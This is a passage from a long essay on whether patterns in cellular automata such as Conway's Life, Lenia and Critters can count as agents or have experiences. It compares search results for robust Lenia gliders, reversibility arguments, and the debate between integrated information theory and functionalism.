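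A fixed routine would be less likely to work if the random part started at an unknown density, or contained walls, glider streams and machinery that the designer had never seen. To succeed in most of these surroundings, a pattern would have to detect which kind it was in and adjust. Such surroundings would be closer than plain ash to the ones Krakovna and Kumar were looking for.

In *Life inside the game of life*, Gotts draws another contrast with living things. The replicators imagined for random grids would first clear away the junk and then copy themselves in the empty space. Living replicators exploit the uneven structure of their non-living surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar. A machine in Life would gain nothing comparable from ash, because building there uses up no material. It would have reason to distinguish pieces of ash only if they had to be destroyed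 in different ways.

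## Agents under other rules: Lenia, Critters and their relatives

Several things make it hard to find an agent in Life. For example, its patterns are fragile and need no material. These difficulties may come from Conway's particular rule, so some researchers have replaced the on-off cells with cells that take a continuous range of values, which makes tougher patterns possible. Others prefer reversible rules, under which information is never lost.

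### Conway's rule among its neighbours

A Life-like rule keeps Life's grid but can use any numbers of live neighbours for birth and survival, which gives 2^18 = 262,144 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram sampled several thousand rules of this general kind and found that only a few simple variants of Life were as complex as Life itself. The computer scientist David Eppstein doubted that gliders were as rare as this suggested, and in *Which "Life"-Like Systems Have Gliders?* he looked for them under many other rules.

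The ordinary glider can also fly under rules other than Conway's. While it crosses an empty grid, its dead cells never have more than five live neighbours and its live cells always have between one and four. The other eight of the 18 combinations of cell state and neighbour count never occur, so changing the rule for them doesn't affect the glider's flight. The same glider therefore flies under 2^8 = 256 rules, about one in a thousand of those based only on cell state and neighbour count. These rules differ in the debris a glider meets and in its chances of surviving a collision.

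McCrum and Kee (2024), in *Conway's Game of Life as an Analogue to a Habitable World*, looked for measurements that single out Life as especially lifelike. They compared it with 100 randomly chosen rules on three tests:

- **Unpredictability.** They ran all 65,536 fillings of a four-by-four patch for 100 steps. The final populations varied more under Life than under most other rules.
- **Order.** Random grids ended up more orderly under Life than under most rules, though some rules scored better. A rule that kills everything gets the best score.
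- **Integrated information.** This measure, written Φ, expresses how far a system is more than the sum of its parts. Life scored lower than most rules.

In the third result, Life's Φ was low, although McCrum and Kee had suggested that high Φ might be a sign of life. They reinterpret the low score as a sign that Life is close to a critical point. They could calculate Φ only for a two-by-two grid, which is too small for a glider. Comparing Life with randomly chosen rules is also a weak test, because about half of those rules make every cell of an empty grid come alive at the first step. None of the tests detects individuals, so a rule could pass them all without producing anything like an agent.

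Shrestha, Reimers and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dynamics in Heterogeneous Life-Like Cellular Automata*, gave each cell its own rule, which neighbouring empty sites could inherit with mutations. Cells also aged and died. Activity continued for all 10,000 steps of the experiment, whereas ordinary Life settles down. Their counts of cells and rules show that change continued, but not that anything in the system maintained itself.

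### Larger neighbourhoods

Gaul's *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata* is a first attempt to extend Beer's analysis of self-maintaining patterns beyond Life. Gaul began with Larger than Life, a family of automata in which each cell responds to a bigger square of cells than in Life. Under one of these rules, a cell responds to the 121 cells in an 11-by-11 square centered on it. A dead cell comes alive if 34 to 45 of those cells are live, and a live cell survives if 33 to 57 are.

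This rule has a six-by-six block. Each cell in the block has all 36 live cells in its neighbourhood, so it survives. A dead cell beside the block has at most 30, which is too few for a birth. Beer's definitions of processes and the links between them carry over almost unchanged, but the border is now five cells wide. The difficulty is the size of the network. Gaul estimates that if a block still counts as a block while it recovers from small changes, the number of allowed forms grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood.

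In RealLife, where space is continuous, there may be too many forms to list even in principle. Gaul proposes tracking the density of live area around each point instead. The simplest case is the block, which persists as long as the density everywhere in its border stays below the level needed for birth. Mathematicians have proved that stationary blocks exist in RealLife, but not that moving patterns do, and any that exist may never repeat exactly. This first attempt therefore covered only the block, which is a weaker candidate for agency than the glider.

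### How Lenia works

Lenia, which Bert Chan introduced in 2019, is the best-known continuous relative of Life. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1, and the update has two parts:

```
U      = K * A                      (weighted average of nearby cells)
A next = clip( A + Δt × G(U) )      (kept between 0 and 1)
```

*A* is the grid of cell values. The kernel *K* weights each nearby cell by its distance alone. The growth function *G* turns the weighted average into growth or decay, and Δ*t* is the size of the time step.

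Life fits this formula. Let each of the eight neighbours count 2 and the cell itself count 1, and set Δ*t* to 1. Let *G* be +1 if the total is 5, 6 or 7, and −1 otherwise. A dead cell with three live neighbours totals 6, and a live cell with two or three totals 5 or 7. No other case falls in that range, so the result is exactly Conway's rule.

Lenia usually replaces this sharp cut-off with a smooth peak. Suppose *G* is +1 when the average is 0.15 and falls to −0.73 at 0.12 and 0.18. With a time step of 0.1, a cell at 0.5 rises to 0.6 if the average is 0.15 and drops to 0.43 if it is 0.12 or 0.18. A cell's value can therefore be slightly wrong and recover, which is impossible when cells can only be live or dead.

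A computer can only approximate Lenia's continuous rules. *Intention to explore the role of discretization in the emergence of self-organization* describes a small glider, *Scutium gravidus*, that is stable with a time step of 0.33 but falls apart at 0.11, where the simulation should be more accurate. It also vanished after 410 steps when the computer stored numbers more precisely, so the simulation's errors are effectively part of the rule that sustains it. Another glider, *Orbium*, tolerated both changes.

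### Searching for patterns that survive obstacles

Most Lenia gliders found by hand are fragile too. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (latest version October 2025), Gautier Hamon and colleagues looked for patterns that keep their shape and keep moving through a field of obstacles.

They gave the grid two layers. One contains fixed discs, which they designed by hand to destroy anything that enters them. The moving pattern has to form in the other layer, whose rule has 132 adjustable numbers. The starting pattern is a 40-by-40 square, which adds another 1,600. The search adjusts both the rule and the starting pattern:

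1. Start with 40 random settings and record where the pattern from each one ends up.
2. Choose a target position, usually a little further away than any reached so far.
3. Take the stored setting that came closest, and in most rounds change it at random.
4. Run it for 50 steps among randomly placed obstacles and compare the result with a disc at the target. Work out how a small change in each number would reduce the difference, and change them all accordingly. This is gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.
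5. Repeat step 4 up to 125 times, test the result among 20 arrangements of obstacles, store it and choose a new target.

Choosing varied targets makes this a diversity search. It also provides a curriculum, because nearby targets require only slow movement and distant ones lie among the obstacles.

The final test lasted 2,000 steps, 40 times as long as a training run. Hamon and colleagues placed 24 obstacles on the grid, one directly in the pattern's path, and repeated the test with 50 arrangements. They called a pattern a sensorimotor agent if it survived at least 95% of these runs.

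| | Diversity search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation runs used in the search | About 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Settings produced | 1,600 | 117,000 |
| Stable moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Sensorimotor agents | 261 | 20 |

For the same amount of computation, the diversity search found 13 times as many sensorimotor agents as the random search. But two-thirds of the moving patterns from the random search passed the obstacle test, compared with just over half of those from the diversity search. Much of the diversity search's advantage therefore came from finding stable moving patterns in the first place. It also found faster ones, including all 91 patterns that exceeded a certain speed among obstacles. Patterns were less robust when Hamon and colleagues left obstacles out of the training.

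They then tried the ten best patterns in conditions that had played no part in training:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 48 obstacles | Almost all survived |
| Moving obstacles | Survived moderate speeds, often died at high ones |
| Cells updating at random times | All survived |
| Random noise in the cells | Survived up to a certain level |
| Noise in the starting pattern | Almost all survived |
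| Pattern made larger or smaller | Mostly survived, with some deaths at 15% of the original size |

Some patterns also escaped dead ends that the researchers drew by hand. Several could share a grid without merging, although each was trained alone. Some pairs travelled together, separated at an obstacle and rejoined, and some collisions produced a third pattern. However, many simpler starting patterns, such as a small symmetrical disc, died.

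### What the optimiser did and what the pattern does

After the search, nothing on the grid is optimised further. The pattern responds to each obstacle using only the local rule, with no central controller and no signal from a distance. An obstacle destroys part of the pattern, which then regrows facing another way. When Hamon and colleagues erased part of a pattern with no obstacle nearby, it also regrew and changed direction, so the turn is a by-product of the repair.

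During training, the optimiser adjusted the numbers so that the pattern's ordinary movement would bring it to the target after 50 steps. The target is not on the grid, and the pattern cannot correct its course towards it. Hamon and colleagues steered some patterns with a movable disc that attracts them, but they added this attraction themselves. They searched at random for an extra rule that produced it and picked the final result by eye.

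The search also differed from natural selection, which changes organisms while the laws of chemistry stay the same. It changed the law that every cell obeys, including the cells of empty space, so the 132 numbers are unlike a genome, which belongs to one organism and not to its surroundings. The result shows that some worlds contain robust moving individuals, but not that such individuals would arise in a world nobody had tuned for them.

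Cool and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing four gliders from Chan's catalogue that no one had optimised for the task. They made regions of the grid "blind" by leaving their cells out of the weighted average and giving the remaining cells more weight. They started each glider in the middle of each of ten environments, facing each of 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from blind regions or skirt them, while the fourth usually died when it met one.

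Cool and colleagues then attached a small blind spot to each part of each glider. A spot on the right generally turned the glider left, and a spot on the left generally turned it right. Large turns happened only after long, distorted recoveries, and the spots that caused them were next to positions where a spot destroyed the glider. They explain this by noting that a Lenia glider has a definite shape but can face any direction, so a disturbance may leave it with the same shape and a new heading. In three of the gliders, the new heading happens to point away from the disturbance.

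The name they chose, agnosiophobia or "fear of the unknown", is too strong, since they say themselves that nothing in the glider represents danger. But Di Paolo's adaptivity requires only that a system respond as it approaches its limits and move away from them, and these three gliders come closer to that than anything in Life. The kernel extends beyond the glider's body, so the turn can begin before the body reaches the blind region, whereas a glider in Life gets no such advance signal. The evidence so far covers only four patterns and one artificial kind of disturbance, and it is unclear why some rules produce turning and others don't.

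### Tuning, matter and food

Moving patterns in Lenia seem to need carefully chosen settings. *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space* (2026) reports that they typically occur in a transition region between two broad kinds of behaviour.

Guillet and Jülicher (2026), in *Continuous Game of Life*, found something similar in a simpler model. They blur the grid twice, once narrowly and once three times as widely, and a function of the two blurs gives a target value for each point:

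```
rate of change of L = target(narrow blur, wide blur) − L
```

With six hand-tuned numbers, this produces small "cells", each with a nucleus and a shell, which can divide, glide or disappear. Raising one of the numbers by about 9% leaves a motionless egg, and lowering it by the same amount produces a glider that travels in circles.

Guillet and Jülicher then added a limited resource that growth uses up and decay returns. As the cells multiply, the resource runs short and growth slows, until the system settles at the boundary between spreading everywhere and staying sparse. Their hand-tuned settings were within about 1% of that boundary, so a shortage of material can do some of the tuning that a researcher would otherwise do. The limited resource also makes patterns depend on outside supplies, unlike gliders in Life. In this version, though, the resource is equally available everywhere,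 so a cell gains nothing by moving elsewhere to get it. They also described a version in which the resource spreads gradually, but have not yet studied how the cells move in it.

Other models conserve the total amount of matter. In *MaCE* (2025), about 61% of randomly generated rules of one kind produced moving pockets of matter, judged by eye after 1,000 steps. Hamon and colleagues found far fewer in ordinary Lenia, 30 in 117,000, but their test was much stricter. Survival is also less impressive when matter is conserved, because a pocket of matter cannot simply vanish or grow without limit.

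*Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) also conserves matter, and lets several species with different rules share a grid and compete for it. This partly answers the objection about evolution, because different patterns can now have different settings. Competition also means that one pattern's success can harm another, which never happens among gliders in empty space.

In neural cellular automata, the local rule is a small neural network, the same in every cell. Researchers have trained such networks to grow a chosen picture and regrow it after damage, and to balance a pole on a moving cart. The regrowth resembles healing, though people chose the picture and built it into the rule through training. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a search covering Life, Lenia and neural automata, in which AI models trained on images and text recognise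 the behaviour researchers ask for. This could find many more candidate agents, but each would still need tests like those of Hamon and colleagues, because looking like an organism is weak evidence of agency.

### Critters, a reversible rule

Lenia, like Life, loses information. A grid with one faint cell and a grid with one slightly brighter cell can both be empty a step later. As far as anyone knows, the basic laws of our physics don't work this way. Critters, which Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus described in 1987, is a two-state automaton whose rule is reversible. It divides the grid into two-by-two blocks and updates each block separately:

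| Live cells in the block | What happens | Live cells afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All four cells flip | 4 |
| 1 | All four flip | 3 |
| 2 | Nothing | 2 |
| 3 | All four flip, then the block turns by 180 degrees | 1 |
| 4 | All four flip | 0 |

At the next step the blocks shift diagonally by one cell, so effects can spread. No two blocks lead to the same result, so anyone who knows the present grid can work out the previous one. Empty space becomes full and then empty again, so it is easiest to look at every second step, where the number of live cells is always the same.

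On a finite grid, a reversible rule must eventually return to the starting state. There are finitely many states, so one must recur. If the first to recur were a later state, it would have two different predecessors, one from each time it was reached. A reversible rule allows only one predecessor, so the first state to recur must be the starting one. This may take an enormous number of steps, since even a ten-by-ten grid has about 10^30 states.

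A similar argument shows that something must escape whenever two spaceships collide, so they cannot vanish, as two gliders can in Life, or leave only a stationary object behind. If everything stayed within some finite region after the collision, its states would eventually repeat. Running the rule backwards would then repeat the same states forever, all within that region. But running it backwards must also send the two spaceships back the way they came, and eventually out of the region.

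### What reversibility would change

Alex Altair, an alignment researcher, argues in *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* that conclusions about agents and optimisation are more likely to carry over to our universe if the model is reversible, as our physics is. Altair also dislikes how easily objects in Life disappear or destroy each other. Christiano, discussing Flint's control question, wished for a replacement that was about as rich as Life but had conservation laws and reversibility.

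Under a reversible rule, the answer to the control question as Flint posed it would be no. Once the designer has fixed the corner, each of the 2^(10^60 − 10^40) possible surroundings must lead to a different final grid, but only about 2^(0.08 × 10^60) grids match a given smiley face in at least 99% of their cells. Nearly all surroundings would therefore end up as something else, however intelligent the pattern in the corner was. The pattern could succeed only if the surroundings started out orderly, for example nearly empty. The task remains conceivable in Life because many different grids can turn into the same one.

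Eaters would also be impossible under a reversible rule. After an eater in Life absorbs a glider, no trace of the glider remains on the grid. Under a reversible rule, a pattern can return to its old shape only if something else carries away the information about what happened. This limits the definition of an optimising system that Krakovna and Kumar formalised, because a large set of starting grids can never shrink into a small set of final ones. Part of the grid can still become more orderly, just as the inside of a refrigerator cools while heat leaves at the back.

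Altair goes further in the comments, arguing that a finite reversible world allows no long-term optimisation because it visits every state it can reach equally often. A reader objected that an optimiser might influence which states are reachable through the choice of starting state. That is true, but Flint's definition requires reaching a target from many starting states, which is different from choosing a good one.

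In *Any serious survey of constructions in Margolus Critters?* (2019), the enthusiast pcallahan proposed feeding a machine an endless stream of gliders, since no pattern in Critters can create them from nothing. Other gliders would carry away unwanted information, much as heat leaves a real machine. One device splits such a stream so that, of every five gliders that arrive, two continue, one goes up, one goes down and one goes back. Even a simple reflector moves when a glider hits it, and needs a second glider to push it back. pcallahan thought a machine that could build anything was possible but had not made one.

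The need for incoming gliders makes self-replication harder to demonstrate than in Life, but it may help the study of agency, because a machine that needs material could benefit from searching for it. In pcallahan's scheme, however, the gliders arrive in a stream, so the machine would not have to search.

Reversibility is only one feature of physics. Readers of Altair's post pointed out that a real object can move at many speeds without changing its structure, whereas a glider's pattern determines its speed. A model of organisms may not need to be reversible. Margolus observed that creatures inside a reversible automaton could not keep track of all the correlations between cells, so for practical purposes disorder would increase for them as it does for us. An irreversible rule with a limited food supply might therefore capture the physics that matters to a bacterium.

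One reader recommended Lenia instead, because its patterns are sturdier and gradient descent can search for them. They are sturdier partly because they lose information. A glider that regrows its shape after damage keeps little trace of the damage beyond a new position and heading. Under a reversible rule, which preserves all information, it could heal in the same way only by moving the rest of the information about the damage elsewhere.

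## Whether anything on the grid could have experiences

Nothing in the tests required a Lenia glider to feel anything, although one that turns away from a blind region may look as if it has felt something. Likewise, an observer can treat the chess computer made of gliders as having beliefs without assuming that it has experiences.

The question of whether a pattern on the grid could have experiences is easy to confuse with whether the machine running the grid could. Somebody might think that a laptop running Life feels nothing while a sufficiently complicated pattern on it does, or that the hardware has some dim experience unrelated to the gliders on the screen. Twinkle, McMullin's imagined machine of a million little boxes wired to their neighbours, helps separate the two questions because it would show the same gliders as a laptop but has completely different wiring.

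### The functionalist answer

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it affects other states, and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, if a brain has experiences because of how its parts affect one another, anything with the same organisation has them too, whether it is made of neurons, transistors or gliders. Life is Turing-complete, so if any computer program could have experiences, some Life pattern would have them too, whether it ran on a laptop or on Twinkle.

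A functionalist has no reason to say the same of a single glider, whose organisation is nothing like a brain's. Functionalism alone doesn't specify which kind of organisation produces experience. *Does neural computation feel like something?* points out that only some of the brain's computations are conscious, and that it is unclear why.

The usual objection is that a simulated brain should feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that "simulation" covers several different relations. They require a system to respond correctly to interventions, and its states to be real divisions in how the system works rather than labels chosen by an observer. A film of a Life run shows the right cells at every step, but painting out a live cell in one frame doesn't change the next frame, whereas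 deleting a cell in a real run changes what follows. A computer made of gliders seems to meet both requirements, since removing a glider from a stream turns a 1 into a 0 and the computation continues with the new value.

Kanai and Ma also look inside the system. Their example has two on-off variables and an input:

```
x next = y
y next = x XOR input      (1 if exactly one of the two is 1)
```

Suppose three machines produce the same outputs. The first repeatedly overwrites two registers, the second is a long chain of gates with a new pair for every step, and the third looks up its answers in a table. In the first machine, an experimenter can hold one register at 1 and watch the effects at every later step. The chain has no single part that plays that register's role throughout, and the table need not have one either. Kanai and Ma therefore treat the three as different in ways that may matter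 for consciousness, whereas a functionalist who considers only inputs and outputs would treat them as the same.

They conclude that if experience depends on this kind of organisation, then a simulation with that organisation has the experience, and anyone who disagrees must identify a structure that the simulation lacks. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, biological naturalists think consciousness requires a living, organic substrate, which would rule out everything in Life. Integrated information theory offers a different answer.

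### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory, or IIT, by starting from experience and asking what kind of physical system could have it. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, list five properties that they believe every experience has. It exists for the one who has it, it is specific, it is a single whole, it has definite borders, and it has a structure. They turn each property into a requirement on a system's causal power over itself. In outline, the calculation goes like this:

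1. Take a set of units, such as neurons or logic gates, and work out how its present state constrains its own previous and next states.
2. Divide the set in two, replace the signals from one part to the other with noise, and measure how much of that causal power disappears.
3. Find the division that makes the least difference. The loss at this weakest point is the system's integrated information, Φ.
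4. Compare sets that overlap. Only the one with the highest Φ, called a complex, has an experience.

If one part of a system doesn't affect the rest, Φ is zero. A chain of gates in which signals only run forwards therefore has no experience, however clever its output.

Causal power includes what a unit would do in other circumstances. Tononi and Koch (2015) argue in *Consciousness* that an inactive neuron contributes to experience as much as an active one, but one that a drug prevents from firing contributes nothing. On Twinkle, a dead cell would count but an unplugged box would not, although both lamps are dark.

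### Which automata score highly

Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *The Intrinsic Cause-Effect Power of Discrete Dynamical Systems*, applied the theory to Rule 110 and the other one-row automata of the same kind. There are 256 such rules, which fall into 88 groups once mirror images and swaps of live and dead count as the same. Albantakis and Tononi joined five or six cells into a ring, treated each cell as a physical unit, and averaged Φ over a sample of states (six of the 32 for a five-cell ring). They compared the results with Wolfram's four classes of behaviour:

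| Wolfram's class | What usually happens from a random start | Average Φ |
|---|---|---|
| I | All cells end up the same | Zero or low |
| II | The row freezes or repeats | Zero to intermediate |
| III | Chaos | Highest |
| IV | A mixture of order and disorder | Intermediate to high |

Under Rule 204, every cell keeps its own state and ignores its neighbours, so Φ is zero. Under Rule 90, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now. A single cell's state gives no information about the next step, but two cells together can determine the next state of a third. For this reason, Rule 90 has a high Φ on a five-cell ring, though its Φ is lower on rings with an even number of cells.

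Albantakis and Tononi conclude that a high Φ is probably necessary for complex behaviour but not sufficient, since some class II rules have Φ values about as high as those of rules with much more complicated behaviour. They explain this by distinguishing what a system *is* from what happens in it. Rules 2, 74 and 106 produce the same pattern from a single live cell, yet they differ in causal structure because they would evolve differently from other starting states.

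This makes IIT a poor guide for anyone looking for experiences in gliders. Rule 106 is the highest-scoring rule in class IV. Under this rule, a five-cell ring whose cells are all dead never changes, yet it has a high Φ, and all 31 possible combinations of its cells have causal power that their parts lack. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* accepts such results, and suggests that a system that never changes might experience "pure presence". Under IIT, any experiences Twinkle had would belong to a set of boxes, and an empty grid could be as good a candidate for having experiences as a busy one.

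*Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) used a different measure from IIT's, with a similar name. It estimated this measure from 600 steps of a row of 10,000 cells, and found higher values in class IV automata and, within a run, at gliders, blinkers and collisions. The measure is based on the states that actually occur, while IIT gives equal weight to every state the system could be in. So a high value at a glider doesn't imply, under IIT, that the glider has an experience.

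### Aaronson's objection

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, argued that Φ can be enormous in systems that nobody would call conscious. He used a simpler definition, which counts the bits that each part of a system passes to the other:

```
EI(A→B) = entropy of B's next state, if A's present state is random
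          and B's is fixed
Φ(A,B)  = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)
```

The system's Φ is the value for its weakest division, after an adjustment that prevents very unequal divisions from being chosen automatically. Aaronson's main example is a system that multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, much as a DVD player does when it corrects errors. Every part of the output depends on every part of the input, so with enough numbers Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. He added that a suitable network of simple gates would also have a Φ that high, even if each gate had only a few connections.

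Tononi replied with an essay in which he accepted the conclusion and extended it. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi said even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. Such a grid is a cellular automaton built in hardware.

We can use the same definition to estimate roughly what Φ would be for Life. Suppose Twinkle's boxes form a square of 1,000 by 1,000. If we divide it down the middle, only the 1,000 boxes on each side of the line have neighbours across it, so at most 1,000 bits can cross each way in a step, which limits Φ to 2,000 bits. Even when every cell is dead, more than 400 bits would cross the line each way, because the calculation makes the cells on one side random, and some of them would cause births on the other. A single line of boxes can be divided by cutting just one link, however long the line is, so its Φ stays tiny.

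Aaronson found it odd that a sheet of logic gates should feel something when a line of them feels nothing. This contrast also depends on the version of integrated information theory. Albantakis and Tononi used a version in which Φ under Rules 30, 106 and 110 grew almost exponentially as they lengthened a ring of cells from three to seven.

Tononi defended the idea of a conscious grid by describing what it is like to look at a blank wall. The experience seems empty, but it includes countless points, each with a place and a distance from the others. He argued that something physical must produce these relations, and that a grid has the right structure to do so. Aaronson answered that seeing a wall may feel like something even if being a wall does not, and that a rope also looks like a row of ordered points.

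Tononi also argued that science often overturns common sense. Aaronson replied that a word like "consciousness" gets its meaning from a few clear cases. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, he argued, we would throw away the thermometer. He also pointed out that Tononi relies on common sense selectively. Tononi counts it in IIT's favour that the theory implies that the cerebellum is unconscious, since people who lose it remain conscious. But the cerebellum might have an experience of its own that nobody hears about, and if Tononi can dismiss that possibility by common sense, Aaronson can dismiss the conscious grid the same way.

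This last argument is the hardest to answer. It removes much of the reason for believing a theory that implies a grid of gates has experiences, though it doesn't prove that the grid has none.

### The same behaviour with a different causal structure

IIT gives another reason to separate a pattern from the machine that runs it. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) considered pairs of small systems made of on-off units, where one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other. The two were functionally equivalent but differed in experience according to IIT. Findlay and colleagues showed that this result holds whatever the simulated system does, and concluded that a computer might simulate the neurons of a brain without having the brain's experiences.

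A laptop running Life illustrates why. On Twinkle, each box acts directly on its neighbours, but in the laptop the states of neighbouring cells sit in memory and don't directly affect each other. The processor fetches them, works out the next state and writes it back, using the same circuits it would use for a spreadsheet. *Consciousness* (2014), an earlier version of Tononi and Koch's paper, predicts that the hardware would break down into many tiny complexes with low Φ, partly because each transistor connects to so few others. The small number of connections can't be the whole reason, since gates in the grid that Tononi considers conscious also have few.

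The two theories therefore disagree about most of the cases:

| Case | Functionalism | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| A glider on a laptop | No experience | None in the glider, and next to none in the laptop |
| An empty grid on Twinkle | No experience | Possibly some, in the boxes |
| A brain simulation made of gliders, on a laptop | The brain's experiences, if the simulation has the right organisation | Next to none |
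| The same simulation on Twinkle | The same as on the laptop | Depends on the causal links between boxes, or between larger groups of them |

IIT does what Kanai and Ma ask of anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious, because it identifies a structure that the laptop lacks. A functionalist can still ask why that structure should matter. The simulated brain would remember, plan and describe its feelings exactly as the original does, but IIT implies that it would have no feelings and that its descriptions of them would be false.

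### Whether local rules can produce a unified whole

Another argument would rule out experience in every cellular automaton. Experience is unified, in that a person who sees a flash and hears a bang has both in a single experience. But each cell's next state in Life depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, and "the glider moves" is just a summary of what the cells do. So, the argument goes, the grid contains many small events but no whole that could have an experience.

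Functionalists reply that unity is also a matter of organisation. The flash and the bang belong together because the person can remember them together, compare them and act on both. This requires bringing together information from different places, which local links can do given enough time. Tononi and Koch say that split-brain patients, who have lost the connection between the two halves of the brain, have two separate minds. If so, unity in people depends on ordinary connections between parts, and a pattern in Life can have those.

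Poundstone's self-reproducing computer would be about three million cells across, so information from opposite edges would need at least about 1.5 million steps to meet. A unified moment of experience that drew on the whole pattern would have to last at least that long. But signals also take time to cross a brain, and Tononi and Koch suggest that experience there occurs on a scale of about a hundred milliseconds.

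Defenders of IIT also reject the argument, even though unity is central to their theory. The rings that Albantakis and Tononi studied have only local links, and many of them form irreducible wholes. Locality does impose limits, since two cells on opposite sides of a six-cell ring share no inputs or outputs and so have no joint causal power beyond what each has alone. The ring as a whole can still have a high Φ.

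The argument needs the stronger premise that an experience must be a single thing at the lowest level of physics, perhaps a field or a quantum state. Nothing in Life meets that condition, but studying Life can't tell us whether experiences in brains do.

### Why running the grid cannot settle it

Running Life cannot show which of these theories is true, because all of them are compatible with every fact about which cells are live at each step. A functionalist and a defender of IIT could watch the same simulated brain report pain and disagree about whether it is in pain. Calculating Φ would not help, since a high value is evidence of experience only if IIT is true.

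Evidence has to come from subjects we have independent reasons to think are conscious. Tononi and Koch describe experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response. The response is widespread and varied when people are awake, but local or uniform in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. They count this as a successful prediction of integrated information theory (IIT). But a functionalist would also expect a brain to lose consciousness when its parts stop exchanging information, so the result does not show whether a simulation of that exchange would be conscious.

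## Comparing the cases: what a toy model can establish

Researchers have proposed very different things on the grid as agents, or as steps towards agents. The table compares the main proposals with a bacterium.

| Case | What counts as the individual | Criterion | What it withstands | Where its goal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glider, as Beer studies it | Five live cells and 17 dead ones | A closed network of processes | About one in 786 possible surroundings, for one step | It has none, unless continuing to exist counts |
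| Chess computer made of gliders | The whole machine | Treating it as a believer makes prediction easier | Very little, since stray debris can break it | Its programmer |
| Eater, as Krakovna and Kumar study it | Seven live cells on the starting grid | Reaching one target from many surroundings | A glider on one exact path | Whoever names the target |
| Gliders found by calculation | Cells or events linked by statistics | Shared information | Mostly untested | None |
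| Flint's corner pattern (hypothetical) | A machine in the corner of a huge grid | Control of a much larger region | It would have to cope with 99% of random surroundings | Its designer |
| Lenia patterns found by Hamon and colleagues | A moving patch of active cells | Surviving 95% of runs among obstacles | Obstacles, noise, irregular updates | The researchers, during the search only |
| Three Lenia gliders tested by Cool and colleagues | A moving patch of active cells | Turning away from "blind" regions | Many encounters with such regions | Nobody supplied one |
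| *E. coli* | A cell that builds its own membrane | Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions | Many changes in its surroundings | Its need to keep rebuilding itself |

The patterns that withstand the most disturbance are the ones that took people the most work to find. None of the cases on the grid clearly combines wide tolerance with a goal of its own. The three untrained Lenia gliders come closest, though the evidence covers only one artificial kind of disturbance. The cases cannot be ranked on one scale, because a pattern that does well by one criterion may fail another.

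### What a small simulation can do

A thought experiment shows what follows from a set of assumptions. Galileo asked what would happen if heavy bodies fell faster than light ones and somebody tied a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair weighs more than either stone, so it should also fall faster than both. Anyone can follow this reasoning in their head. *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock, 2000) describes simulations as thought experiments whose consequences also follow from their premises, but not obviously. For example, the R-pentomino's five live cells and Conway's rule determine that it settles after 1,103 steps, but nobody could have found that number just by thinking about them.

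In *The View From Elsewhere* (Wheeler, Bullock and colleagues, 2002), a set of short statements by eight researchers, the philosopher Michael Wheeler rejects the comparison between simulations and thought experiments. He holds that thought experiments take place in the imagination, and he groups simulations with the mathematical models of biology. Simulations can drop some assumptions that biologists make only to keep the mathematics manageable, such as infinite populations. On either view, a simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they hold in the physical world.

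A model can be useful even if it leaves out most of the thing it models. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, distinguish a model from an instantiation, which is a real example of the thing under study. A model of autonomy need not be autonomous as long as it helps explain autonomy, and it may do so by failing in an instructive way. *Complexity and evolutionary simulation models in cognitive science* lists three uses for simulations: rethinking theoretical assumptions, generating hypotheses and proving that a concept can work.

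The firmest results in Life are proofs that something is possible. A two-state grid can contain a universal computer, and in Lenia, a pattern can get past obstacles with no central controller. One example is enough to prove such a claim, even if it is rare and was hard to find.

One example can also refute a claim that something is necessary. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe a case from robotics. Yamauchi and Beer had built simulated agents that learned whether a light marked a hidden goal, and had divided the job among separate sub-networks. Tuci, Quinn and Harvey suspected that the division was unnecessary, and they used simulated evolution to produce a robot that learned the task with a network whose connections were fixed. So learning does not require changes in a network's connections. The eater is a similar counterexample to the idea that a system must contain a description of its target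 in order to return to it. Such refutations persuade only people who accept the example. Someone who defines learning as a change in connections will reply that the robot did not learn.

Simulations also help expose vague definitions. Mark Bedau remarks in *The View From Elsewhere* that purely verbal theories often sound plausible until somebody tries to make them concrete enough to simulate. For example, Krakovna and Kumar's definition of an optimising system turned out to cover every finite pattern. These trivial cases became hard to miss once they had to specify which starting grids and targets they meant.

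Finally, Life provides test cases with known answers. A method for finding individuals in raw data ought to find gliders, and we learn something about the method if it gives a block a perfect score instead. With data from a brain or a large neural network, nobody could be sure whether such a result was a mistake. However, we know which patterns are gliders or blocks, but have no agreed list of which are agents, so Life is a much better test for detectors of moving objects than for detectors of agents.

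### Why a simulated world is not a source of data

Some modellers want more from simulations. Bullock's *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds* discusses the mathematician John Casti's suggestion of replaying a Super Bowl many times in a video game to find out whether the real result was a fluke. The replays would mainly show how the game's programmers had rated the two teams.

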